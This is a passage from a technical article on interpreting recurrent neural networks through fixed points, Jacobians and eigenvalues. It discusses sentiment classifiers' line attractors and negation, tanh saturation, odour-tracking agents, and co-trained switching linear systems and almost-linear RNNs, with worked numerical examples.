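Others have since adopted the method. For instance, *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* uses left eigenvectors to identify which inputs move a network along its line attractors. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites the finding itself in a survey of what transformer researchers can learn from work on recurrent networks.

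### Why the steady-state gain does not suit text

For a sentiment classifier, the steady-state gain would describe an endless review consisting of one word. Real reviews are short compared with the slowest mode, and the difference is large. With a time constant of 1,000, the eigenvalue is e^(-1/1000) = 0.9990, and the steady-state gain of the mode is 1/(1 - 0.9990), or about 1,000. Holding the input for 175 steps gives

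(1 - λ^175)/(1 - λ) = 0.1605/0.0009995 ≈ 161.

The steady-state gain is therefore about six times too large, even for a review that repeats the same word from beginning to end. The table gives the same calculation for other time constants.

| Time constant | Effect of one word left after 175 steps | Gain if held for 175 steps | Steady-state gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 83 | 100 |
| 500 | 70% | 148 | 500 |
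| 1,000 | 84% | 161 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 92% | 168 | 2,000 |
| No decay (λ = 1) | 100% | 175 | none |

As with Tab-TRM, the steady-state gain exaggerates the slowest modes. By this measure, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 is ten times as strong as one with a time constant of 100, but over an actual review it is about twice as strong.

Small errors in the eigenvalue can also cause large errors in the steady-state gain. Across the fixed points of the Yelp LSTM, the slowest time constant ranges from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Increasing it from 500 to 2,000 tokens quadruples the steady-state gain but raises the 175-step gain by only 13%. A perfect line attractor, whose eigenvalue is exactly 1, has no finite steady-state gain. The steady-state gain is therefore least useful for networks that retain information well across the whole review.

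For text, the 175-step gain divided by 175 is the average weight of a word over all the positions it could occupy. For the slowest mode this is 161/175, so a word in a random position retains, on average, about 92% of its initial effect.

### How far the linear system can be trusted

To test the linearised dynamics, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took the network's actual state at each step of a test review, found the nearest fixed point, and used the Jacobians there to predict the next state. The typical error was around 10% of the length of the true next state.

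As with Tab-TRM's surrogates, predicting the change in the state would be a harder test than predicting the state itself. If a word moves a state of norm 10 by 0.5, predicting no movement gives a relative error of only about 5%.

Errors also build up when the linear system starts each step from its own previous prediction, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor accuracy of their linearised classifier. The slow mode makes this worse because it preserves an error along the line just as well as it preserves the effect of a word. With a time constant of 1,000, the same error at every step adds up to 161 times its size over 175 steps. Independent random errors partly cancel, but still add up to about 12 times the size of a typical one.

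Switching to the nearest fixed point at every step should help. Sussillo and Barak tried this with a 100-unit network that receives pulses at random times and outputs the average of the last two. They replaced the network with linear systems at 2,000 slow points, always using the closest one. At each pulse, the network must store the new value and move the previous one to a different place in memory. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one. For pulses between roughly -1 and 1, these correspond to typical errors of 0.08 and 0.27, so the linear systems stored new values well but moved old ones rather poorly.

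With several fixed points, the Jacobian changes from step to step, and its eigenvalues at each point do not in general determine how inputs affect outputs, as *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) notes. On a line attractor, they may still be a good guide. The slow mode stores information along the right eigenvector at one fixed point, and the left eigenvector at the next point determines how much of it carries over. If the dot product of these two vectors is close to 1, almost nothing is lost between the points. This is likely if the line bends gently and the fixed points are close together.

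In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) identify the choice of fixed point and the accumulation of errors as two of the main difficulties in linearising a trained network. These difficulties led them to train a network together with its own linearisation.

### More classes, and networks without a line

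A network needs only one slow mode to choose between positive and negative. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to other tasks. A network that sorts news articles into N topics needs to track only N - 1 relative scores, and it has N - 1 slow modes. With three topics, the fixed points fill a rough triangle, and each corner corresponds to a topic. A word like "football" pushes the state towards the sports corner by about the same amount wherever the state is in the triangle.

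Networks trained to predict star ratings have two slow modes, rather than the single line from one star to five that one might expect. The modes roughly track how positive a word is and how strong it is. Several uses of "poor" therefore don't have the same effect as one "horrible", and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars. A word's influence in such a network consists of two numbers, and keeping only the slowest mode would lose one of them.

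Some text classifiers have no line or plane of fixed points. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied networks that sort short requests into seven types, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. They searched for fixed points from over 25,000 starting states but found only a handful of separate points. A GRU with 16 latent dimensions had three stable points and four saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. Near a saddle, a word could matter mainly by pushing the state to one side or the other, so its influence would depend heavily on the words before it.

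The sentiment networks include an exception, a vanilla RNN trained on Yelp that has an unstable oscillation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) also describes networks that accumulate evidence without moving along slow points.

### Why adding up words cannot handle "not"

A running total of positive and negative words ignores their order, which lowers accuracy on Yelp. The bag-of-words classifier in the 2019 study was 93.4% accurate on Yelp and the GRU 95.8%, although on IMDB the bag-of-words classifier beat all four networks. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp test review and found that the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 points, to around the level of a bag-of-words model. The GRU must therefore be using word order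 in a way that the line attractor doesn't explain.

Negation is an obvious candidate, and a fixed linear system with a linear readout can't represent it. Suppose that "not" adds n to the final score, "good" adds g and "bad" adds b. Because effects simply add in a linear system,

score of "not good" - score of "not bad" = (n + g) - (n + b) = g - b.

Because the contributions of words add, "not" shifts the scores of "good" and "bad" by the same amount. If the system rates "good" above "bad", it must also rate "not good" above "not bad", by exactly the same margin. Extra modes or different time constants don't change this, since the contributions still add. The system can't represent "extremely" either, which should widen the gap between "good" and "bad". Using several fixed points along the line doesn't help if each word has about the same influence at all of them.

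Negation is also hard to explain additively in today's language models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, point out that "not" can apply to any concept, so alone it gives no information about which answer is right. They found that two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, build a combined representation in which "not gas", for example, promotes solids and liquids. The models also suppress the negated concept, but this contributes less.

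### How a GRU changes the meaning of the next word

To see how a recurrent network solves the problem, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first invented a toy language whose ordinary words have values from -2 to 2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and another, like "not", flips the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to keep a running total over random 50-word texts.

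The GRU again had a line attractor, but the modifiers pushed the state away from the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and for four steps after "not", exactly as long as each modifier's effect was supposed to last. While the state was off the line, the network responded differently to the next word, which in the linearisation means that the modifier changes the input Jacobian. Linearising in the input alone, at the state just after the modifier, reproduced about 92% of the next word's effect on the score.

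The linearisation on the line still contains information about modifiers. At the fixed point closest to the state after "extremely", one very fast mode carries the displacement that the word causes. For "not", a pair of oscillating modes carries it. When the researchers removed the fast mode's share of the displacement, "extremely" no longer had any effect on "bad", and removing the oscillating pair's share did the same for "not". But the formula for word influence gives these modes hardly any weight, because they decay within a few steps, long before the end of a text. The formula would therefore make "not" seem almost irrelevant, even though it reverses the contribution of the next four words.

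Modifiers aren't labelled in real reviews, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for them. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started the Yelp GRU on the line, fed it the word, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed. Most words caused little change, but a small number caused a great deal. These included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as some words that are not obviously modifiers, such as "two", "worst" and "poisoning".

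After a modifier, the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where the modifiers pushed the state. Negators pushed it into one region of this plane and intensifiers into another. The effect faded with a mean time constant of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. With a time constant of 4.3, only about 10% of the effect is left after ten tokens, so "several words" would be closer than the tens of tokens the paper describes.

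### Adding a product of state and input

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the changing input Jacobian by adding a few terms to the fixed one:

J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + ((h - h*)·m_1) A_1 + ((h - h*)·m_2) A_2 + ...

Here h* is a point on the line and h is the current state. Each m is a direction away from the line, and each A is a fixed matrix that determines how a displacement in that direction changes the effect of every word. The formula is bilinear because multiplying this Jacobian by a word vector x gives products of the state and the word, which no linear system has. One added term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifier words, two captured 96%, and three 98%.

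A made-up example with one added term shows how this produces negation. Let "good" contribute 1 + a × s to the score and "bad" contribute -1 - a × s, where s is the displacement from the line and a = -1.5. With no modifier, s is 0 and the contributions are 1 and -1. If "not" sets s to 1 for the next word, they become -0.5 and 0.5, so "bad" scores higher than "good". With a time constant of 4.3, s falls to 0.39 four words later, and the contribution of "good" has risen to 0.41. An intensifier can shift the state the opposite way along the same direction, and s = -1 would raise the contribution of "good" to 2.5.

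Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this account most directly by removing the displacement while the network was running. At every step, they deleted the part of the state that lay in the modifier directions. The GRU then processed "This movie is not awesome" much as it did the sentence without "not", but it still added up positive and negative words. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Deleting randomly chosen directions had a negligible effect.

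They also tested whether a simple model with the same ingredients could match the GRU. They added 400 modifier words to a bag-of-words classifier. Each modifier changes the weights of the words after it by an amount that decays exponentially. Some versions also gave special treatment to the beginning and end of a review.

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% |
| With beginning and end effects | 94.37% |
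| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76% |
| With modifiers that have their own word weights | 95.40% |
| With modifiers, beginning and end effects | 95.63% |
| GRU | 95.84% |

The full version closes about 90% of the gap between the bag-of-words classifier and the GRU. On IMDB it reached 90.75% accuracy, ahead of the GRU at 89.63% but behind the LSTM at 91.59%. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models work the same way, since they could be right about different reviews. Comparing their scores on each review would be more convincing. The deletion experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the GRU itself.

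The vanilla RNN, by contrast, showed no clear set of modifier directions, hardly changed its response to "awesome" after "not", and lost no accuracy when the words were in random order. For that network, a list of separate word influences may leave out little.

### The beginning and end of a review

The Yelp GRU also gives extra weight to words at the start and end of a review, but only one of these effects is compatible with a fixed linear system.

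Words near the end of a review have extra influence because their initial effect has not fully decayed. A positive or negative word has a large effect on the score at first, which falls to a lasting level over about 50 tokens. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the extra effect to two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. The linear formula includes these modes in its sum, but a reading that keeps only the slowest mode leaves them out. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review, which gives the extra effect time to fade, lowered test accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews.

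The first few words of a review count for more because the network's starting state, which is learned in training, lies far from the line, on the same side as the intensifiers. Removing its displacement in the two modifier directions lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews, while removing two random directions made no difference. A fixed linear system can't give the first words extra weight this way, because its starting state adds the same amount to the score whatever those words are. If all its modes decay, it gives the first words less weight than later ones, because their effects have had longer to fade.

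## Networks that do the same task with different eigenvalues

Most of the sentiment classifiers learned the same mechanism, a line of fixed points with one slow mode. Networks trained on simpler tasks can differ much more. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, trained many small networks on four tasks. Networks that performed equally well differed in how many eigenvalues they had outside the unit circle (absolute value above 1) and in whether these were real or complex. The networks' activity stayed bounded, although such eigenvalues would make a linear system's activity grow without limit.

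### Four tasks with pulses

Each network has two inputs and one output. A pulse arrives at one input, at both or at neither, and the network must then hold its output high or low. In the OR task, the output goes high after any pulse. In AND it goes high only if both inputs receive a pulse, and in XOR only if exactly one does. In the flip-flop task, a pulse at one input sets the output high, a pulse at the other resets it to low, and repeating the same pulse changes nothing.

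The main networks have 50 units and the update

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + W_in x(t)),

with a linear readout. Jarne trained all the weights on 15,000 noisy examples, starting W either from random normal entries or from a random orthogonal matrix, whose eigenvalues all lie exactly on the unit circle. There were more than 20 networks for each task and starting condition.

Training barely changed the distribution of the weights, whose standard deviation moved by less than 0.5%, but a few eigenvalues of W left the unit circle while the rest stayed inside. Among networks trained on AND and XOR, more than 70% had at least three eigenvalues outside, usually one real and a complex pair. In about 10% of networks the eigenvalues outside were all real, and a few networks had more than two complex pairs outside. Networks trained on OR mostly ended with three eigenvalues outside if they started from an orthogonal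 matrix, and most often with a single real one if they started from normally distributed entries.

Jarne matched these eigenvalues to the units' activity after a pulse. The units settled at constant levels when a real positive eigenvalue lay outside the unit circle, and oscillated indefinitely, each with its own amplitude and phase, when a complex pair did. The output could still be flat, because the readout adds up the units' activity and the oscillations can cancel. The complex pair usually went with the low output and the real eigenvalue with the high one, but in some networks this was reversed. Oscillating networks were as accurate as the others.

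Jarne classified the networks one by one using noise-free inputs, which is a weak test of whether the resting state is stable. A network that starts at exactly zero and receives no input stays there, even if the slightest disturbance would drive it away.

Networks trained on harder tasks also differ in their eigenvalues. Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, trained 100-unit networks to respond after a learned delay. Some timed the delay with a slow ramp and had a real dominant eigenvalue, while others timed it by the number of oscillations and had a complex pair. The two groups performed comparably.

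### Why the activity stays bounded

According to Jarne, eigenvalues outside the circle don't make the activity diverge because a diverging network could not do its task and because tanh flattens large values. The second reason is enough on its own. The output of tanh always lies between -1 and 1, so even an untrained network with enormous weights could not diverge.

A network with a single unit, no input and a weight of 1.5 follows h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t)). Near zero, tanh(1.5h) is almost equal to 1.5h, so small states grow by about 50% per step and zero is an unstable fixed point. The curve flattens as h moves away from zero, and the state settles at about 0.86 or -0.86, where tanh(1.5h) = h.

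One step multiplies a small disturbance by a factor called the local multiplier. Because the derivative of tanh(z) is 1 - tanh²(z), this multiplier is 1.5 × (1 - h(t+1)²). When h(t+1) is 0.86, it is about 0.39, so disturbances shrink quickly. The table shows a run starting at 0.1 and a second run starting a tiny distance away.

| Step | State | Local multiplier | State of the linear system | Gap between the two runs, relative to the start |
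|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.47 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.35 | 0.23 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.14 | 2.56 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 2.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 5.77 | 0.12 |

The linear system is a good guide for the first few steps and useless by the tenth. With a weight of -1.5, the state would end up alternating between 0.86 and -0.86, so the same saturation produces an oscillation. (The linear variant of the insurance network has no saturating units in its update, so this argument can't rescue its eigenvalue of 1.44.)

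The condition for growth also depends on whether time is continuous or discrete. Jarne analyses the linearised network in continuous time, where a mode grows if the real part of its eigenvalue is above 1. But the trained networks run in discrete steps, where a mode grows if the absolute value of its eigenvalue is above 1. An eigenvalue of -1.2 therefore implies fast decay under the continuous rule, but growth with a change of sign at every step under the discrete one. Jarne's networks with negative eigenvalues outside the unit circle did oscillate very fast, as expected under the discrete rule.

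### Three spectra of one network

For a tanh network of any size, the Jacobian with respect to the state is

J = D W,

where D is a diagonal matrix with the entry 1 - h_i(t+1)² for unit i. These entries lie between 0 and 1 and fall as a unit saturates. W is fixed after training, but D depends on the state and the input, so one network has many Jacobians and many spectra.

The eigenvalues of W are those of the Jacobian at the point where the state, the input and any offsets are all zero. They describe how small activity near zero begins to grow, decay or oscillate.

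At a stable fixed point, D stays the same from step to step, so powers of the Jacobian describe how a small disturbance changes over several steps. The Jacobian's eigenvalues describe how the settled network recovers from that disturbance.

D changes at every step along a trajectory, so the effect of an early disturbance on a later state depends on the product of the Jacobians between them, not on the eigenvalues of any single Jacobian.

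In the one-unit network, the weight, the multiplier at the stable point and the actual run give very different results for a disturbance over ten steps. The weight alone implies that the disturbance grows by a factor of 1.5^10 ≈ 58, while the multiplier at the stable point implies that it shrinks to 0.00009 of its original size. In the actual run, it first more than triples and then shrinks to 0.12 of its original size.

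It's tempting to treat the eigenvalues of W as a worst case, since saturation only makes the entries of D smaller. This is safe for a single unit but not for several. Take

W = [[4, -4], [4, -4]],

whose eigenvalues are both zero. If a constant input partly saturates the second unit so that its slope is 0.5, the Jacobian becomes [[4, -4], [2, -2]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The two rows of W had cancelled exactly, and weakening one of them spoils the cancellation. A network whose weight matrix has no growing modes can therefore have them at the states it visits.

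### Agents that track an odour

In *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021), Singh, van Breugel and colleagues computed both the weight spectrum and the Jacobians along a trajectory. They used reinforcement learning to train 14 agents to steer a simulated flying insect to the source of an odour, and analysed the best five. The odour drifts in separate puffs, and the wind may change direction. Each agent has a network of 64 tanh units, which receives the wind velocity and odour concentration 25 times a second and each time chooses how far to turn and move.

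Before training, the eigenvalues of W lay inside the unit circle. After training, all five agents had some eigenvalues outside it, including at least one real eigenvalue above 1. Singh and colleagues write that these eigenvalues, together with the inputs, drive the network's dynamics. This account applies near the zero state, but an agent in flight may spend little time there.

They also looked for fixed points and found none. When an agent had lost the plume, its state followed a rough cycle, which took 17 to 28 steps in four of the five agents. Because there was no fixed point to linearise around, they computed a Jacobian at each state the agent visited, over 1,738 steps from six flights. They kept only the eigenvalues with an absolute value of at most 1, converted them to time constants and averaged these over the steps. The table shows these averages and the number of steps each agent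 goes without odour before it starts behaving as if lost.

| Agent | Five longest time constants, in steps | Steps until "lost" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.5, 81.5, 16.9, 13.5, 8.3 | 30 |
| 2 | 95.7, 61.7, 16.6, 12.0, 9.6 | 25 |
| 3 | 56.5, 13.0, 7.7, 6.8, 5.8 | 35 |
| 4 | 86.4, 51.8, 15.1, 12.4, 9.7 | 38 |
| 5 | 86.2, 27.4, 8.6, 6.6, 5.6 | 25 |

These agents also solve the same task with different eigenvalues. Agent 3 has one slow mode, while agents 1, 2 and 4 each have two.

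Singh and colleagues suggest that the task mainly needs short memories, because most of the time constants are below about 12 steps, or half a second, though they accept that longer memory matters when the wind changes. But a count of modes doesn't measure their importance, and one slow mode could matter more than sixty fast ones. The agents' behaviour suggests longer memories, because they switch to the lost pattern only after 25 to 38 steps without odour. The recurrent agents also generally did better than networks without recurrence that received up to 12 steps of past inputs, especially in changing wind.

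The Jacobians describe the flights imperfectly. Singh and colleagues set the input to zero at every step. Zero was close to the average word in the sentiment networks, but a flying agent probably feels some wind most of the time, and wind changes how saturated the units are. The Jacobian at the actual input would have been just as easy to compute, since D needs only the recorded next state. They also equate the Jacobian at zero with W, although their update includes an offset for each unit. An offset of 1 would reduce a unit's slope at zero to 0.42.

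Because the averages leave out the growing eigenvalues, they can't show whether the network amplifies disturbances during a run. An average time constant can also mislead even when every value in it is correct. In the one-unit run from 0.1, six of the first ten multipliers are below 1, and the mean of their time constants is 21 steps. Almost all of that comes from the multiplier of 0.99, which occurs only at step 4.

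When an agent acts on its surroundings, a disturbance to its latent state changes its next action, which changes the wind and odour it senses afterwards. The Jacobian of the network alone holds these later inputs fixed, so it leaves out part of the disturbance's effect.

In the journal version, *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (2023), Singh and colleagues call for more theory on what the unstable weight modes do.

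### From a spectrum to the influence of an input

Eigenvalues describe local growth, decay and oscillation near the linearisation point. The angle of a complex eigenvalue gives the period of the oscillation, although saturation can change the period once the oscillation is large. Eigenvalues don't show which inputs matter or in which direction they act.

Networks trained on AND or XOR typically have a real eigenvalue and a complex pair outside the unit circle. But when the first input receives a pulse, adding a pulse at the second raises the output in AND and lowers it in XOR. In any of these networks, swapping the two columns of W_in exchanges the roles of the inputs, and changing the sign of the readout weights reverses every effect on the output. Neither change alters W, so the eigenvalues stay the same.

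The same gap exists in a network that is exactly linear. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study linear networks in continuous time that receive a brief pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay T. The network succeeds if

c^T e^((-I+W)T) b = 1,

where b holds the input weights, c holds the readout weights and c^T is the transpose of c. Many combinations of W, b and c satisfy this equation.

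If the aim is to keep the weights small and the delay is not very short, the best solution has one mode that hardly decays and is aligned with both the input and the readout. If the aim is to keep the activity small, a chain of N units works well. The pulse passes from unit to unit, growing at each link, and reaches the readout at the right moment. In the chain that Qian and Pehlevan construct, every eigenvalue corresponds to a time constant of T/N, where T is the delay. With ten units, a mode with this time constant would shrink to e^(-10), or about 0.005%, of its initial size by the end of the delay. The network still reproduces the pulse exactly, so its eigenvalues alone would give a misleading picture of its memory.

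Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme chain, since gradient descent from small weights leads to the slow-mode solution. But in networks between the two extremes, a pattern's share of the activity can also differ from its influence on the output. When Qian and Pehlevan optimised networks for low activity, the patterns that accounted for most of the activity were not the ones that most affected the output.

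Eigenvalues can still matter to performance. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, trained 1,024-unit networks to reproduce a macaque's muscle activity during reaching. By varying how strongly training reshaped the recurrent weights, they obtained accurate networks with different spectra. In some, the eigenvalues formed little more than a random disc, while others also had outliers well apart from the disc. Removing these outliers one at a time, particularly those with large imaginary parts, made the output much worse, whereas removing eigenvalues from the disc had almost no effect. Yet networks that had no outliers to begin with did the task nearly as well.

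Explaining the predictions of one deployed network requires only that network, with its own input matrix and readout, but a claim about how networks in general solve a task requires several trained copies. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks and found that harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weight matrices more different. Larger networks, and networks trained with a penalty that favoured sparse or low-rank weights, were more alike in both respects. Similar dynamics on the training task don't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. Huang and Rajan (2026) report, in a summary of the study under the same title, that training that reshaped the networks more strongly made their dynamics more alike but made their responses to sequences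 longer than those they had trained on more varied.

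## Networks trained together with their own linearisation

Most of the networks described so far were not trained to be easy to linearise. The linear variant of the insurance network was an exception, but its update was purely linear and it was somewhat less accurate. Two other designs keep some nonlinearity and behave like a set of linear systems, with one active at a time. The linear description can then be exact or nearly exact, but each system has its own transition matrix, so a feature no longer has a single gain.

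### Choosing a fixed point and chaining linear steps

The usual search for fixed points finds them but doesn't determine which one to use at a given state. Analysts generally take the nearest. The choice matters even in the earlier one-unit tanh network with a weight of 1.5. After eight steps from 0.1, the network was at 0.83 and the linearisation at 0 had reached 2.56. Switching to the linearisation at the stable point, 0.86, as soon as that point is nearer gives 0.85 after the same eight steps. But just after the switch, the linear system is at 0.72 and the network at 0.58, because neither linearisation is accurate halfway between the points.

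Chaining linear steps causes a second problem. Let d(t) be the gap between the linear system's state and the network's, and r(t) the error of a single linear step taken from the network's true state. As long as both use the same expansion point,

d(t+1) = J_rec d(t) + r(t).

Every error in the linear system's state passes through all the later Jacobians, and any growing mode amplifies it. If the state drifts far enough, it may also be nearest to the wrong fixed point, so the next step uses the wrong matrices. When Smith and colleagues ran a standard linearisation for many steps, it diverged from the network.

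A switching linear dynamical system, an old idea in statistics, consists of a fixed number of linear systems and a rule for moving between them. According to *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024), abrupt switches often produce artefacts when the true dynamics are smooth.

### Training both systems at once

Smith and colleagues' Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS) can use a different expansion point at every step. It runs alongside an ordinary recurrent network F and has its own state, a. A second, smaller network E, the expansion network, takes the previous state and outputs the point to linearise around:

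e(t) = E(a(t-1)).

The state then advances by the first-order expansion at that point:

a(t) = e(t) + J_rec (a(t-1) - e(t)) + J_inp (u(t) - u*).

J_rec and J_inp are the Jacobians of F at the state e(t) and a reference input u*, which is usually zero. Since both come from F, the only weights the linear system adds are those of E. The formula assumes that e(t) is a fixed point of F, because it has no term for movement at e(t) itself.

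Training adjusts the weights of F and E together to reduce a weighted sum of four terms:

- the task error of the nonlinear network
- the task error of the linear system
- the squared distance between e(t) and F(e(t), u*), which is zero at a fixed point
- the squared distance between the two systems' states.

In most of the experiments, the two task errors have a weight of 1, the fixed-point term 100 and the agreement term 10. Training can reduce the agreement term by finding better expansion points or by making F itself more linear around them, and Smith and colleagues intend both.

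### Three experiments

They compared the JSLDS with standard linearisation on two artificial tasks. They measured error as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the network's true state, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Task | Network | Standard linearisation | JSLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| Context-dependent integration | Vanilla RNN, 128 units | 0.385 | 0.009 |

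The JSLDS had a harder test than the standard method because it computed each state from its own previous one throughout whole trials of 25 steps, while the standard method restarted from the network's true state at every step.

In the memory task, three channels receive pulses of +1 or -1, and the network must output the last pulse in each. At each step, each channel is equally likely to receive +1, -1 or nothing, so at least one output has to flip on about 70% of steps. This may be why the standard method's one-step error is much larger here than the 10% in the sentiment networks, where most words barely move the state.

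The two columns describe differently trained networks, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the expansion network. An ordinary GRU solves the memory task with stable fixed points for the eight possible memories and saddle points between them. The co-trained GRU uses eight marginally stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Applying the standard method to the co-trained GRU would show how much of the improvement comes from this new solution.

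In the integration task, the network receives two noisy streams, motion and colour, and a constant cue indicating which one to add up. With or without co-training, it learned a line attractor for each cue, with a single eigenvalue of 1. The left eigenvector of this mode aligned with the relevant stream and was almost orthogonal to the other. The similar fixed points suggest that the improvement here came more from better expansion points than from changes to the network, though co-training could still have made the network more linear away from the fixed points.

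The third experiment used recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. Smith and colleagues put the JSLDS and its GRU inside LFADS, a model that infers firing rates from recorded spikes. The JSLDS used practically the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so a single linear system was enough. LFADS without co-training also learned a single linear system. Smith and colleagues show that the JSLDS follows the GRU closely on sample trials, but they give no error figure to compare with those for the other two tasks.

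### Networks with only a few nonlinear units

A network can also be designed to be piecewise linear. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) studies networks in which only P of the M latent variables pass through a ReLU. The inputs enter outside the ReLU, and the readout is linear.

The signs of the P nonlinear units divide the state space into at most 2^P regions. Within a region, each ReLU either passes its unit's value on unchanged or blocks it, so the update is exactly linear apart from a constant offset. The region's transition matrix consists of the recurrent weights, with the blocked units' outgoing connections through the ReLU set to zero. The input matrix is the same in every region.

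One nonlinear unit is enough for the addition task, in which a network sees a stream of random numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of the marked pair. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, this hand-built network works:

n(t) = number + mark - 1

y(t) = y(t-1) + max(0, n(t-1)).

The mark is 1 for the two chosen numbers and 0 otherwise. Without a mark, n is never positive, so nothing reaches y. With a mark, n equals the number, and y gains that amount one step later. Brenner and Koppe's trained networks solved the task differently, with a slow drift over the whole sequence and sudden shifts at the marked numbers, but their nonlinear units had the same gating role.

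### Which tasks needed nonlinear units

Brenner and Koppe varied P from zero to all the units. The table gives their results for networks with 50 units.

| Task | No ReLU units | 3 ReLU units | 50 ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 8 symbols after 200 steps, accuracy | 58% | 92% | 39% |
| Addition, mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Context-dependent integration, accuracy | about 50% | about 95% | about 95% |

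Classifying IMDB film reviews needed no recurrent nonlinearity, although the word encoder was nonlinear. Accuracy with no ReLU units was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with 100. The network had one slow mode, like the earlier sentiment networks. On handwritten digits and spoken commands, a moderate number of nonlinear units helped slightly.

SCAN, a test in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, needed more nonlinearity. Linear networks translated 20–30% of commands correctly, while networks with 32 nonlinear units out of 128 in both the encoder and the decoder translated over 99.9% correctly. Networks with a linear encoder could reach 99% if the decoder was sufficiently nonlinear, but those with a linear decoder always stayed below 80%.

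Linear networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks together solved only two of them. Networks with one to eight nonlinear units did best with 20 examples per task, and fully nonlinear networks did best with 500.

Brenner and Koppe prove that a linear network cannot solve the addition task. Its output is a sum in which each number's weight is fixed by its position, but the task requires a weight of 1 for marked numbers and 0 for the rest. For the same reason, a linear sentiment network cannot represent "not".

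The other results are weaker evidence of what a task needs, because they also depend on how easily a network trains. A network with 50 ReLU units could behave like one with only three by keeping the other 47 positive, where ReLU is linear, so its poor score on copying must come from training. Brenner and Koppe found irregular training and large gradients in such networks.

Training can also fail when there are too few nonlinear units. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) trained networks with six ReLU units on a three-bit memory task, and only about 29% of runs produced a working network with the minimum number of regions. When they started from a trained network with ten ReLU units, gradually made some of the units linear and retrained the network, about 78% of runs succeeded. A failure at a given P therefore doesn't prove that the task needs more nonlinear units.

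### Feature influence when A and B switch

The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) notes that a switching system is linear only as long as one regime lasts. The same is true of its gains. If A_t and B_t are the matrices used at step t, the effect of a small, constant change in the input after T steps is

B_T + A_T B_(T-1) + A_T A_(T-1) B_(T-2) + ...,

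continuing back to the first step. The order matters, because matrices generally give a different product in a different order. For a network with ReLU units, this sum is exact as long as the change is too small to move the state into another region at any step.

A network with one latent number can show the difference. Its state follows h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + u when h(t) is negative and h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + u when h(t) is positive. If the state starts at -4 and u is held at 1, the state goes to -1, then 0.5, and stays positive.

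| Calculation | Effect of one unit of input after six steps |
|---|---|
| Gain of the negative region | 1.97 |
| Gain of the positive region | 4.69 |
| Switching gain along the run | 4.42 |
| Actual difference between u = 0 and u = 1 | 3.83 |

The switching gain is correct for very small changes around u = 1, but raising u from 0 to 1 also changes when the state crosses the boundary. Raising u from 0 to 2 has an effect of 8.25, more than twice the effect of raising it from 0 to 1.

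The steady-state formula can also give a fixed point outside the region it was computed for. For the negative region, it gives 1/(1 - 0.5) = 2, which lies outside that region, so the network never settles there. The real fixed point is 10, in the positive region. Tamura and Tanaka therefore count a candidate fixed point only if it lies in the region whose matrices produced it. A steady-state gain needs this check as well as a spectral radius below 1.

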